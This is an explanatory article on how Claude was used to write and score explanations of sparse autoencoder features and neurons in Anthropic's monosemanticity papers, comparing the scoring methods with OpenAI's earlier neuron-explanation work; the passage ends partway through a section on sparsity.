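# How Anthropic used Claude to explain and score features in the monosemanticity papers

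## Features, neurons and the explain-and-predict test

Automated interpretability is the use of a language model to describe the internal parts of a neural network, often another language model. In its best-known form, the describing model receives passages of text that strongly activate some part of the network and writes a short explanation of what that part responds to, such as citations or legal terms. To test the explanation, a model receives it along with new text, but not the true responses, and predicts how strongly the part will respond to each word. The explanation scores higher when the predictions are closer to the true responses.

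OpenAI researchers introduced this test in May 2023. Anthropic, which develops Claude, used it in two papers on splitting a model's internal activity into understandable pieces, called features, with Claude writing the explanations and making the predictions. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small language model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product. Both papers used the scores to argue that their features were easier to understand than the model's neurons.

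### Neurons and polysemanticity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number per token, its activation, and a larger activation generally has more influence on later layers.

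Interpreting such a network by finding out what text makes each neuron fire works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so someone who knows only that this neuron is active knows very little about the text.

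The leading hypothesis for why this happens is superposition. A network benefits from representing more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so by using overlapping combinations of neurons. The overlap causes problems mainly when two of the concepts appear together, which is uncommon because most concepts are absent from most text.

Bricken and colleagues first hoped to train models without superposition, but gave up partly because of the following counterexample. A model has one neuron, which either fires or does not. The text contains one of four equally common patterns, A, B, C and D, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A correctly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens,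 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron, even though this model has no superposition.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

That left the option of taking the trained model as it was and looking for better units inside it. A feature, in both Anthropic papers, is a direction in the model's activation space: a weighted mix of the model's internal values that can be more or less present on a given token. To find features, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the first model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. If **x** is the vector of activations on one token, the SAE approximates it as

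$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the activation of that feature on this token, and **b** is a constant offset. Feature activations are never negative, and on any one token nearly all of them are zero. The training objective has two terms that together produce this result. One penalises the gap between **x** and its reconstruction; the other penalises the total size of the feature activations, so that the SAE does best when it rebuilds each vector from few features.

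A feature therefore has one activation per token, as a neuron does, so the same tests apply to both. One feature from the small model fires on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. The neuron whose activations track the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small fraction of what activates it.

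However, the SAE learns to compress activations, and its training objective does not reward features for making sense to people. Researchers have to check afterwards whether they do, and a few attractive examples like the Arabic one are not enough to show that a whole dictionary is understandable.

### The models and the size of the dictionaries

The 2023 model is a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. Most of their analysis concerns a run called A/1, which has 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. On 100 million examples, 168 of these features never fired and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The researchers set both groups aside, leaving 3,636.

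For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, at the middle layer. They chose this location partly because the residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts halfway through the model. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have, to a first approximation, no special meaning, so they compared their features with neurons from the MLP layers.

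Scaling Monosemanticity describes three sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 2% of the features in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest still had about 11.7 million live features, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images.

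At one minute per feature, one person would need about a century of full-time work to read through the live features of the largest Sonnet dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment above any metric they had, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, scored features and neurons blind against a written rubric. He covered 162 features and neurons, across 412 separate stretches of their activation ranges, and the team described even this as labour-intensive.

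### How Bills and colleagues scored an explanation

OpenAI's researchers had already faced the same obstacle with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to try to explain every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

They first ran GPT-2 XL over tens of thousands of 64-token text excerpts and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then showed GPT-4 a few of the excerpts with the highest activations, with each token next to its activation value, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of when the neuron fires. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, reports that showing GPT-4 more than five excerpts hardly improved the scores and that including weaker activations lowered them. *Rethinking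 SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the prompt was modified for neurons that fire on less than a fifth of tokens, so that long runs of zeros would not obscure the pattern.

In the next step, which Bills and colleagues called simulation, GPT-4 received the explanation and an excerpt, but not the neuron's true activations, and predicted the activation on each token as a value from 0 to 10. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces an example in which GPT-4 explained a neuron in the fifth layer as firing on citations. The test text included a reference to the Testament of Moses, with chapter and verse, and the neuron's real activations were consistent with the explanation.

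The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between predictions and truth. With *s*ₜ for the predicted activation on token *t*, *a*ₜ for the true one, and bars for averages over all the test tokens,

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. The score does not depend on units, so the predictions can use a 0-to-10 scale whatever the neuron's actual range.

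The score depends heavily on predicting strong activations correctly and very little on predicting weak ones, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 misses the weak activation on the last token but still scores 0.97. A simulator that predicts 10, 0, 10, 0 and 0 makes the same mistake and also predicts a strong activation on the first token, where there is none, which lowers its score to 0.53.

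Bills and colleagues used correlation partly because it takes less compute. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarize the paper in *Automated Interpretability* and describe a more demanding alternative, ablation scoring. The researchers overwrite the neuron's true activations with the predicted ones, let GPT-2 XL continue running, and measure how much its output shifts. They compare this with the shift from overwriting the neuron with its average value. This checks whether the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model, but it takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable proxy. They also worried that the explainer and the simulator might succeed through wording that means nothing to a person, so they asked people to judge explanations. People tended to prefer those that scored higher.

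The score depends on the choice of test text as much as on the formula. Random excerpts show how a neuron behaves on ordinary text, but most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict. Polysemantic neurons are harder still, because there may be no short explanation for everything they do. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a top-and-random score, computed on a mixture of the neuron's highest-activating excerpts and random ones. Scores on random text alone were much lower.

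### What the scores looked like for neurons

The team scored all 307,200 neurons, and most scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports an average of about 0.15. Just over 1,000 neurons, a third of one percent, scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower in later layers, and much lower for neurons in larger models. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, says that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

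To test whether GPT-4's explanations were causing the low scores, the team had human contractors write explanations too. The human explanations were better, though apparently not by much. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did worse than humans, while other researchers reading the same results described GPT-4 as very close to the human average. Human explanations also scored low in absolute terms. The simulator may be part of the problem, since GPT-4 was worse than people at predicting activations from an explanation. But much of the problem probably comes from the neurons. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) later obtained higher correlations in *NeuronScope* by sorting a neuron's activations into separate meanings before explaining them, as one would expect if polysemanticity had been lowering the scores.

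Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for directions that were easy to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and predict its activations, adjusted the direction so that its true activations fitted the predictions better, and repeated the cycle. The resulting directions averaged a top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the search optimised the same score used to evaluate them. Still, it suggests that the layer contained directions that a short explanation could describe and that no single neuron matched.

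Training an SAE is another way to look for such directions, and it avoids that circularity because explanation scores play no part in the training. Bills and colleagues had used the scores mainly to grade explanations, but with SAE features they can be used to compare the units being explained. If the explainer, the simulator and the test procedure stay fixed while the units change, the difference in average score measures how interpretable one set of units is relative to another.

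Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made this comparison in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic's first paper. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and kept close to the OpenAI protocol. GPT-4 explained each feature from five of its twenty strongest 64-token excerpts. GPT-3.5 then predicted activations on five other strong excerpts and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. (They used the older model because the protocol needs the simulator's probabilities for its answers, and OpenAI's public interface did not supply these for GPT-4.)

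Across 150 features per method, the SAE features scored well above the residual stream's coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The lead shrank in later layers and had almost vanished by the last one. Individual scores were still modest. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one that GPT-4 explained as actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11. All the scores dropped on random excerpts alone, but the SAE features stayed ahead, most clearly in the early layers.

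Cunningham and colleagues accepted a mixture of top-activating and random text as a compromise, because 640 random tokens would probably contain strong activations for only the most common features. Bricken and colleagues objected that for a sparse feature, such a mixture mostly tests whether the model can distinguish a large activation from zero, so they drew test text from the feature's whole range of activations instead.

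## How Claude explains a unit and predicts its activations

Bricken and colleagues kept the outline of the OpenAI method but changed most of the details, largely so that an explanation covering only part of what a feature or neuron does would no longer score well. They ran the same procedure on both, so "unit" below means either.

For example, one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 fires on the word "the" in writing about machine learning. The word is easy to spot in the feature's strongest examples, but a good explanation also has to include the subject matter.

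### Writing the explanation

For each unit, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 a set of 49 text examples showing how strongly the unit fires. They held back a separate set of 60 for the test.

| Kind of example | Shown for the explanation | Held back for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Top activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two from each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| Top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
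| Total | 49 | 60 |

An activation interval is one of several evenly spaced bands between zero and the unit's maximum. If a unit's maximum is 6.5 and there are thirteen intervals, each band is 0.5 wide. (The paper gives eleven intervals for the human scoring, while the counts in the appendix imply thirteen. It does not explain the difference.)

Bills and colleagues had shown GPT-4 only a neuron's strongest excerpts. Bricken and colleagues thought this was a mistake, which they had also made in earlier work. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top examples, with the others appearing only at weaker activations. An explainer given only the top examples will describe one meaning, and a test on top examples will confirm it. OpenAI's data had suggested that showing the explainer weaker activations lowers the score, but if the aim is to find out whether a unit has one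 meaning, the lower score is more accurate for a polysemantic unit.

The ten out-of-context examples address a different mistake. For the machine-learning feature, they are passages that contain "the" but have nothing to do with machine learning. Without them, Claude could reasonably conclude that the feature fires on "the" wherever it appears. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI got a similar benefit with a slower method. They reported that scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. Anthropic's procedure has no revision step, but its first prompt includes one kind of counterexample.

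Claude also received the interval label for each example and a list of the output tokens that the unit most promotes and most suppresses. GPT-4 had worked from the input text alone. Cunningham and colleagues followed the same protocol and suspected that the lack of output information was one reason for their weak results in later layers, where a feature's effect on the output is often the best clue to its meaning.

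The prompt showed activations as whole numbers from 0 to 9, whereas Bills and colleagues had used 0 to 10. It included eight demonstrations in which people reasoned through examples for other features before giving an explanation. The researchers told Claude to be succinct and not to list specific tokens that activate the unit. An explanation that lists tokens would turn the prediction step into word matching.

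### Predicting activations on new text

Claude predicts the activations in a new conversation, where it has the explanation but cannot see the examples used to write it. The prompt contains the 60 held-back examples, each nine tokens long, with a blank after every token for the predicted activation. It leaves out the interval labels and the output tokens. It also reuses the eight demonstration features to show what completed predictions look like. Claude then writes each token followed by a number, which gives 540 predictions per unit.

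Bills and colleagues instead read off the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each value from 0 to 10 at each token, and averaged the values weighted by those probabilities. If GPT-4 gave 0 a probability of 80% and 10 a probability of 20%, the prediction was 2. This method keeps the model's uncertainty, but it requires access to the probabilities. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), like Cunningham and colleagues, had to replace GPT-4 with a version of GPT-3.5 because GPT-4's probabilities were not available. Having the model write a number avoids this problem but loses some information, since a model that assigns a 20% probability to a strong activation will probably just write 0.

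GPT-4 also handled one excerpt per prompt, whereas Claude answered all 60 examples in a single reply. Bricken and colleagues did this to save compute and acknowledged that a separate prompt for each example would be better. With everything in view at once, Claude can compare the examples with one another, and their order could reveal which ones are strong. The researchers therefore shuffled them. (OpenAI's published files list each neuron's strongest excerpts first, as Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out.)

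The bigger change is in the test examples. Bills and colleagues mixed top and random excerpts, whereas Anthropic draws 30 of its 60 examples from the activation intervals, 24 of them from outside the top interval. Claude therefore also has to get the middle and bottom of the range roughly right.

Another 20 examples, a third of the test, show the unit's top tokens out of context. If the explanation of the machine-learning feature mentions only the word "the", Claude will predict strong activations in all 20 and be wrong about nearly all of them.

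*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented case that shows why a test needs examples like these. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If the test uses five top excerpts and five random ones, it can reveal the error only when "2001" occurs in a random excerpt. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%. Otherwise, the explanation can get a perfect score.

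Anthropic's out-of-context examples would not catch this error, though, because they would contain "2000" in other settings, perhaps as a price, but not "2001". They catch explanations that name the right word and ignore its context, but can miss those that add a wrong word.

The researchers removed duplicate examples, so a few units had fewer examples than the table shows. They dropped any unit with fewer than 20 examples, but this affected a negligible number of features.

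### From predictions to a score

The explanation score in the 2023 paper is a Spearman correlation, where Bills and colleagues had used Pearson. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks:

$$\rho = r\big(\mathrm{rank}(s),\ \mathrm{rank}(a)\big)$$

Here *s* stands for the predicted activations and *a* for the true ones, and tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy.

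Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9, and Claude predicts 0, 0, 5, 0 and 8. The four true zeros share the ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and the 9 gets 5. Among the predictions, the three zeros get rank 2 each, the 5 gets rank 4 and the 8 gets rank 5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.79, and Pearson's coefficient on the original numbers is 0.81.

The two measures give different scores when the error is small. If Claude predicts 1 instead of 5 on the third token, Pearson rises to 0.99 because 1 is close to 0, but Spearman stays at 0.79 because the ranks have not changed. Missing a weak activation also lowers Spearman more than Pearson. In the earlier example with true activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, a simulator that missed the 2 scored 0.97 on Pearson and 0.79 on Spearman.

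Spearman correlation suits a test that samples the whole activation range because it gives weak activations some influence on the result. Bricken and colleagues do not say whether they chose it for this reason. They also computed Pearson scores for comparison with Bills and colleagues, and the distributions and overall conclusions were almost identical.

Sometimes Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually 0. The correlation is then undefined, because its formula divides by zero, so the researchers gave these cases a score of zero. That seems fair, since a constant prediction contains no information about where the unit fires. As a result, a score of exactly zero usually means that Claude predicted a constant, and the distribution of scores has a visible bump there.

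### Importance scoring

A test with 30 examples from the activation intervals is nothing like ordinary text, where a typical feature is almost always silent. Bricken and colleagues wrote that completely random text would be the most principled choice, and that they added the other examples to get a more accurate correlation. Importance scoring is their way of correcting for this afterwards. Each token in the test gets a weight:

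$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for tokens in random examples} \\ d \times p_k & \text{for tokens in examples from interval } k \end{cases}$$

where *d* is the unit's density, meaning the fraction of all tokens on which it fires, and *p*ₖ is the fraction of its non-zero activations that fall in interval *k*. Out-of-context examples take the weight of the top interval. The researchers then compute the Spearman correlation with these weights.

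This is right in principle, but for sparse features it puts nearly all of the weight on text where the feature is inactive. For example, a feature might fire on one token in 10,000, which is well within the usual range of one in a thousand to one in a million. The ten random examples contain 90 tokens with a weight of 1 each, for a total of 90. The other 50 examples contain 450 tokens with a weight of at most 0.0001 each, for a total of at most 0.045, or about 0.05% of the overall weight.

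Overly narrow explanations then score well, and slightly broad ones score very badly. In a simplified case, the only predictions are "fires" and "does not fire", each interval example contains one firing token, and the random examples contain none. A narrow explanation that accounts for only half of the feature's firing, by weight, but produces no false positives scores 0.71. An explanation that gets every firing token right but produces one false positive among the 90 random tokens scores about 0.01.

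Bricken and colleagues made the same objection in general terms, noting that a feature can score well if Claude predicts zero almost everywhere, which rewards explanations of what the feature does not fire for. They reported importance scores in the appendix and kept the unweighted correlation as their main measure.

Importance scoring also lowered the scores of features much more than those of neurons, and many features' scores fell to nearly zero. The researchers attribute this to neurons firing more often on random text, which means the random examples test both where a neuron fires and where it does not. On average, 88% of a feature's true activations in the random examples were zero, compared with 54% for neurons.

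The 88% figure is odd, because a feature that fires on one token in a thousand should be at zero on 99.9% of random tokens, and most of these features are supposed to be rarer than that. The random examples may not have been simple random draws from the dataset. If so, giving them a weight of 1 is not quite right either.

The researchers' objection to the measure they set aside holds whichever units score higher, even though the measure made their own features look bad. Ninety random tokens are far too few to test a feature that rarely fires. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, fewer than one test in a hundred would include even one firing token, and it would take 100,000 random tokens per feature to expect ten. The unweighted score doesn't measure how well an explanation would do on ordinary text, where chances for false alarms are far more common than real activations.

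### Testing the explanation on output tokens

The explanations described so far cover only the text that makes a unit fire. OpenAI listed this as a limitation of its own work. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might track the number of sentences. An explanation based on inputs cannot distinguish the two.

In a one-layer model, a unit's effect on the output is easy to calculate. The MLP is the last step before the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, so each unit has a fixed weight for each token that shows how much the unit raises or lowers that token's logit. The machine-learning feature, which fires on "the", raises the logits of words that could come next, such as "dataset" and "classifier".

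In a second test, Bricken and colleagues checked whether Claude could use the same explanation to predict which tokens a unit promotes. They gave Claude the explanation and 100 tokens, of which 50 were random and 50 ranked from about 10th to 60th among the tokens the unit promotes most. For each token, Claude answered yes or no to whether it could plausibly come next after the unit fires. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Both features and neurons scored above that on average, and features scored higher than neurons.

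This test has the advantage that the SAE is trained only on activations, not on the output weights. If a feature's outputs match its explanation, the training objective cannot have caused the match.

However, the evidence is not entirely independent of the explanation. Claude saw the ten most promoted tokens when it wrote the explanation, so the researchers left those ten out of the test. But if the top ten are all machine-learning nouns, the next fifty probably include many more. An explanation that mentions such nouns will help Claude find them even if the explanation is wrong about the inputs.

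A more thorough test would put the predicted activations back into the model and measure how well the model still works, much like the ablation scoring that Bills and colleagues had tried on single neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered doing this for a whole layer and estimated that simulating 100,000 features on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices. A proper evaluation would need many passages.

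### Explanations that contained the full reasoning

The demonstrations included reasoning before each explanation, so Claude also reasoned first. It was supposed to put the final explanation between answer tags so that a program could extract it. Sometimes it left the tags out, and the program then passed the entire reasoning to the prediction step as if it were the explanation.

This matters because the reasoning is much longer and often includes specific words that the unit fires on, which Claude was instructed to avoid. It happened for 19% of neurons, 13% of features, and 15% of features from a control model with shuffled weights.

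The researchers compared the scores of units with long and short explanations and found no significant difference. Neurons had long explanations most often, so if the extra words did raise scores, they would have made the gap between features and neurons look smaller than it is.

The check is not conclusive, because the long and short explanations belong to different units. Claude may have been more likely to omit the tags when a unit was confusing. If so, the leaked words could have raised scores by about as much as the units' difficulty lowered them. Scoring the same units again with the reasoning removed would have settled the question.

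### What the score depends on

A unit gets a high score only if it follows a pattern that fits in a short explanation, Claude finds that pattern, and Claude can apply its description to new text. A low score can come from a failure at any of these steps. Cunningham and colleagues note that language models sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token. For example, a feature that always fires just before a closing bracket follows a simple rule, but it could score badly if Claude looks for the pattern only in the tokens where the feature fires.

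In the original OpenAI work, scores for the same neurons depended on the models used. Average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, though only slowly, according to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, and larger models were also better at predicting activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that pipeline choices dominate the variance in scores of this kind.

A score of 0.6 from Claude therefore cannot be compared directly with a score of 0.6 from GPT-4, which came from different text, a different formula and a different way of extracting the predictions. The 2023 paper's comparison between features and neurons is fairer, because it used the same prompts and the same model for both. It still assumes that Claude's weaknesses affect both kinds of unit about equally. If Claude is especially good at recognising single words, for example, units that respond to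 single words will look more interpretable than units that respond to something equally definite but harder to recognise.

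## Comparing features with neurons in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons in their one-layer model, using Adam Jermyn's blind ratings and Claude's predictions of activations. A year later Templeton and colleagues repeated the prediction test on Claude 3 Sonnet and added a rating meant for more abstract concepts. Features did better than neurons in every comparison, but some of the margins are more reliable than others.

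### The human ratings

For each unit, Jermyn first formed an interpretation from text that activated it, sampled across its whole range of activation levels, and from the output tokens it promoted. He then gave points according to a rubric.

| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
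| If some output tokens did not fit, whether a gap in effect size separated them from those that did | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because full marks for the output tokens rule out the extra point. Jermyn scored 412 intervals, about two and a half per unit. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form a hypothesis about it. The researchers considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, a threshold they called "very subjective."

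A gap that wide is unlikely to come from the details of the rubric. The 12 is a little generous as a score for an interval, though, because only the five points for highlighted tokens depend on the interval. The other items concern the interpretation as a whole, and a feature with full marks on those would get 9 and pass the threshold even in an interval where none of the text fitted the interpretation. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since Jermyn co-wrote the paper and could probably guess that a unit firing on a jumble of unrelated text was a neuron.

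### Claude's predictions

Claude's explanations also scored higher for features than for neurons. Bricken and colleagues call the difference significant and chart the two distributions, but their text gives no average for either group. They do, however, give averages for the second test, in which Claude used the explanation to judge which output tokens a feature or neuron promotes.

| Accuracy on output tokens | Features | Neurons |
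|---|---|---|
| Mean | 74% | 58% |
| Median | 74% | 53% |

The median better describes the typical neuron. Someone who guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 53 is an ordinary result for a guesser, while 74 is almost five standard deviations above chance. The neurons' mean is higher than their median because some neurons scored much higher than the rest, and the explanations for those neurons did carry information about their output.

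The feature averages leave out the 292 features that fired extremely rarely, and Bricken and colleagues say that almost none of them make sense. Leaving them out raises the features' mean only slightly. If all 292 had been included and scored 50%, the mean would be about 72% instead of 74%.

### What happens at weak activations

Jermyn's ratings also showed that a feature's stronger intervals fitted its interpretation better than its weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this may be because some features are not quite right. If the SAE has learned a direction at a slight angle to the ideal one, the feature will also respond a little to something else. A direction that is 10 degrees off picks up about 17% of whatever lies along the perpendicular direction it leans towards (the sine of 10 degrees is 0.17), which would appear as weak activations on unrelated text.

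Some of the apparent misfits come from the measuring instrument, however. For a few simple features, the researchers replaced human judgment with a formula. To check a feature that fires on DNA sequences, they calculated how much more likely a string *s* is as DNA than as ordinary text:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{DNA})}{P(s)}$$

The first probability treats DNA as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the formula often disagreed with the feature. In a sample of these disagreements the researchers checked, the feature was right in all but two cases, because the text was DNA with a space or punctuation mark in it, which the formula did not allow for.

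Bricken and colleagues note some caveats to both the human and the automated experiments, but after inspecting many features, they do not believe these affect the results. One caveat is that a random sample counts every feature equally, however little it matters to the model, so the average score could be high even if the most important features were hard to understand. The researchers invite readers to check this by sorting the published features by measures such as maximum activation.

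### The same test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues first examined 50 random features and 50 random neurons from Sonnet. The neurons seemed much harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. The team then ran the 2023 procedure on 100 random features and 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, wrote the explanations and made the predictions.

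*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that the features were "significantly more interpretable on average" than neurons. As in 2023, a chart shows the distributions but the text gives no averages, so the size of the gap is hard to state. It also would not be comparable with the 2023 gap, because both the model under study and the model doing the explaining had changed.

A hundred units per group is enough to detect a large difference in averages, but too few to reveal much about unusual features. If 1% of the features in a dictionary were of some strange kind, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 37% of the time.

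### Rating specificity from 0 to 3

A formula like the one for DNA works only when a concept corresponds to a recognisable set of tokens. Many Sonnet features are more abstract. One fires on errors in code, which no list of tokens would capture. It responds to the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence about directions. It also responds to division by zero.

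Templeton and colleagues therefore had Opus grade passages on which a feature fires, according to how well the feature's description matches the highlighted text.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The description is irrelevant to the whole passage, compared with ordinary internet text |
| 1 | The connection is vague, or is not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | The description loosely fits the highlighted text, or fits something near it |
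| 3 | The description clearly identifies the highlighted text |

The grades measure specificity, meaning how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. (In medical testing, "specificity" means something else, the share of healthy people who test negative. The quantity here is closer to what machine-learning researchers call precision.)

Grading is easier for Opus than the prediction test, where it has to predict the activation on every token. Here it only has to recognise a match, which suits a concept like a coding error that may be spread over a whole line. The disadvantage is that Opus is shown where the feature fired before grading, so it may find a connection that it would not have predicted. The researchers checked some of the grades by hand and found them generally correct.

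"Scaling Monosemanticity" first applied the rating to four features, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, with roughly 1,000 activations of each. The researchers chose these features because they were straightforward to interpret, and did not present them as typical. Opus rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the descriptions, but its grades fell as activations weakened. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

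Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons. A weak activation may represent Sonnet's low confidence that the concept is present, or a weaker relation to the concept. The SAE may also have separated the features imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at weak activations. The first two reasons would make weak activations part of how the feature works, while the others would be errors in the SAE or the description, and the grades can't be used to tell which reason applies.

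There is disagreement about how much the weak activations matter. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes on the paper, estimates from its chart that at least 90% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are in the weak part of the range. A typical passage where the feature is active would therefore count as irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own rating. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to shut down a model whenever its code-error feature fired, because most of the alarms would be false. A higher threshold would remove many false alarms but miss some real errors.

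Templeton and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, and that rounding small ones down to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. Counting activations can give a very different result from weighting them by size. Suppose a feature fires 100 times, 95 times with an activation of 0.2 on unrelated text and five times with an activation of 8 on text that fits its description. Only 5% of its activations fit the description, but those five make up 68% of its total activation.

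Both ways of counting seem legitimate, but for different problems. The first suits an alarm that goes off at any activation, and the second is closer to what the feature contributes to the model. The explanation score is closer to the second because its examples are spread over the intervals, so a bottom interval with many activations has no more influence than an interval with few.

Finally, Templeton and colleagues had Opus rate random features and random neurons, taking the neurons from the layer before the one where they had trained the SAEs. The features' activations were again significantly more specific than the neurons'. Opus graded only text on which a feature or neuron fired, so the features could not have scored higher by staying silent on other text.

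### What specificity leaves out

A feature can have perfect specificity and still miss most instances of the concept. Ruling this out requires measuring its sensitivity, meaning how reliably it fires when the concept is present, which can't be done using only text on which the feature fires.

For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a feature in their small model whose strong activations are almost all on apostrophes, but it does not fire on all apostrophes. Other features respond to them in particular settings, such as "we'll" or "don't". If the first feature were described as "apostrophes", Opus could give every strong activation a 3, and nobody could tell from the grades that the description was too broad.

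Larger dictionaries probably make such descriptions more common, because they tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, one of which fires on single digits in these strings. In Sonnet, a San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven narrower features in the largest. If Opus described all eleven as "San Francisco", each would look specific.

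The prediction test helps detect explanations that are too broad, because they can lead Claude to predict activations on text where the unit doesn't activate. But the test uses only 60 short passages, which may leave out many instances of the concept.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure sensitivity rigorously at scale, because doing so requires an unbiased collection of text about the concept, which is hard to generate. A feature's failure to activate on relevant text is also hard to interpret, because the feature may represent something narrower than anyone could tell from its examples. In that case, the feature is correctly inactive and its description is wrong.

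Even for simple concepts, a formula can correlate weakly with the matching feature. In 2023, the base64 formula had a correlation of only 0.38 with the activations of the main base64 feature. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which also picks up hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. For Hebrew script, the correlation was 0.55, partly because another feature responds to the first byte of many Hebrew characters.

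Templeton and colleagues ran a small check of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, using the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. The feature fired strongly on all of them and had the highest average activation of any feature. This is good evidence that it represents the bridge rather than the English name, but few mentions of the bridge are as clear as an encyclopedia's opening sentence. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation on each occurrence, which would at least cover ordinary mentions.

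### Whether sparsity explains the gap

Features fire much less often than neurons. On random text in the 2023 study, 88% of feature activations were zero, compared with 54% for neurons. Sonnet's features are sparser still. Fewer than 300 are active on an average token, so in the dictionary of about a million features, the average feature fires on fewer than three tokens in 10,000.

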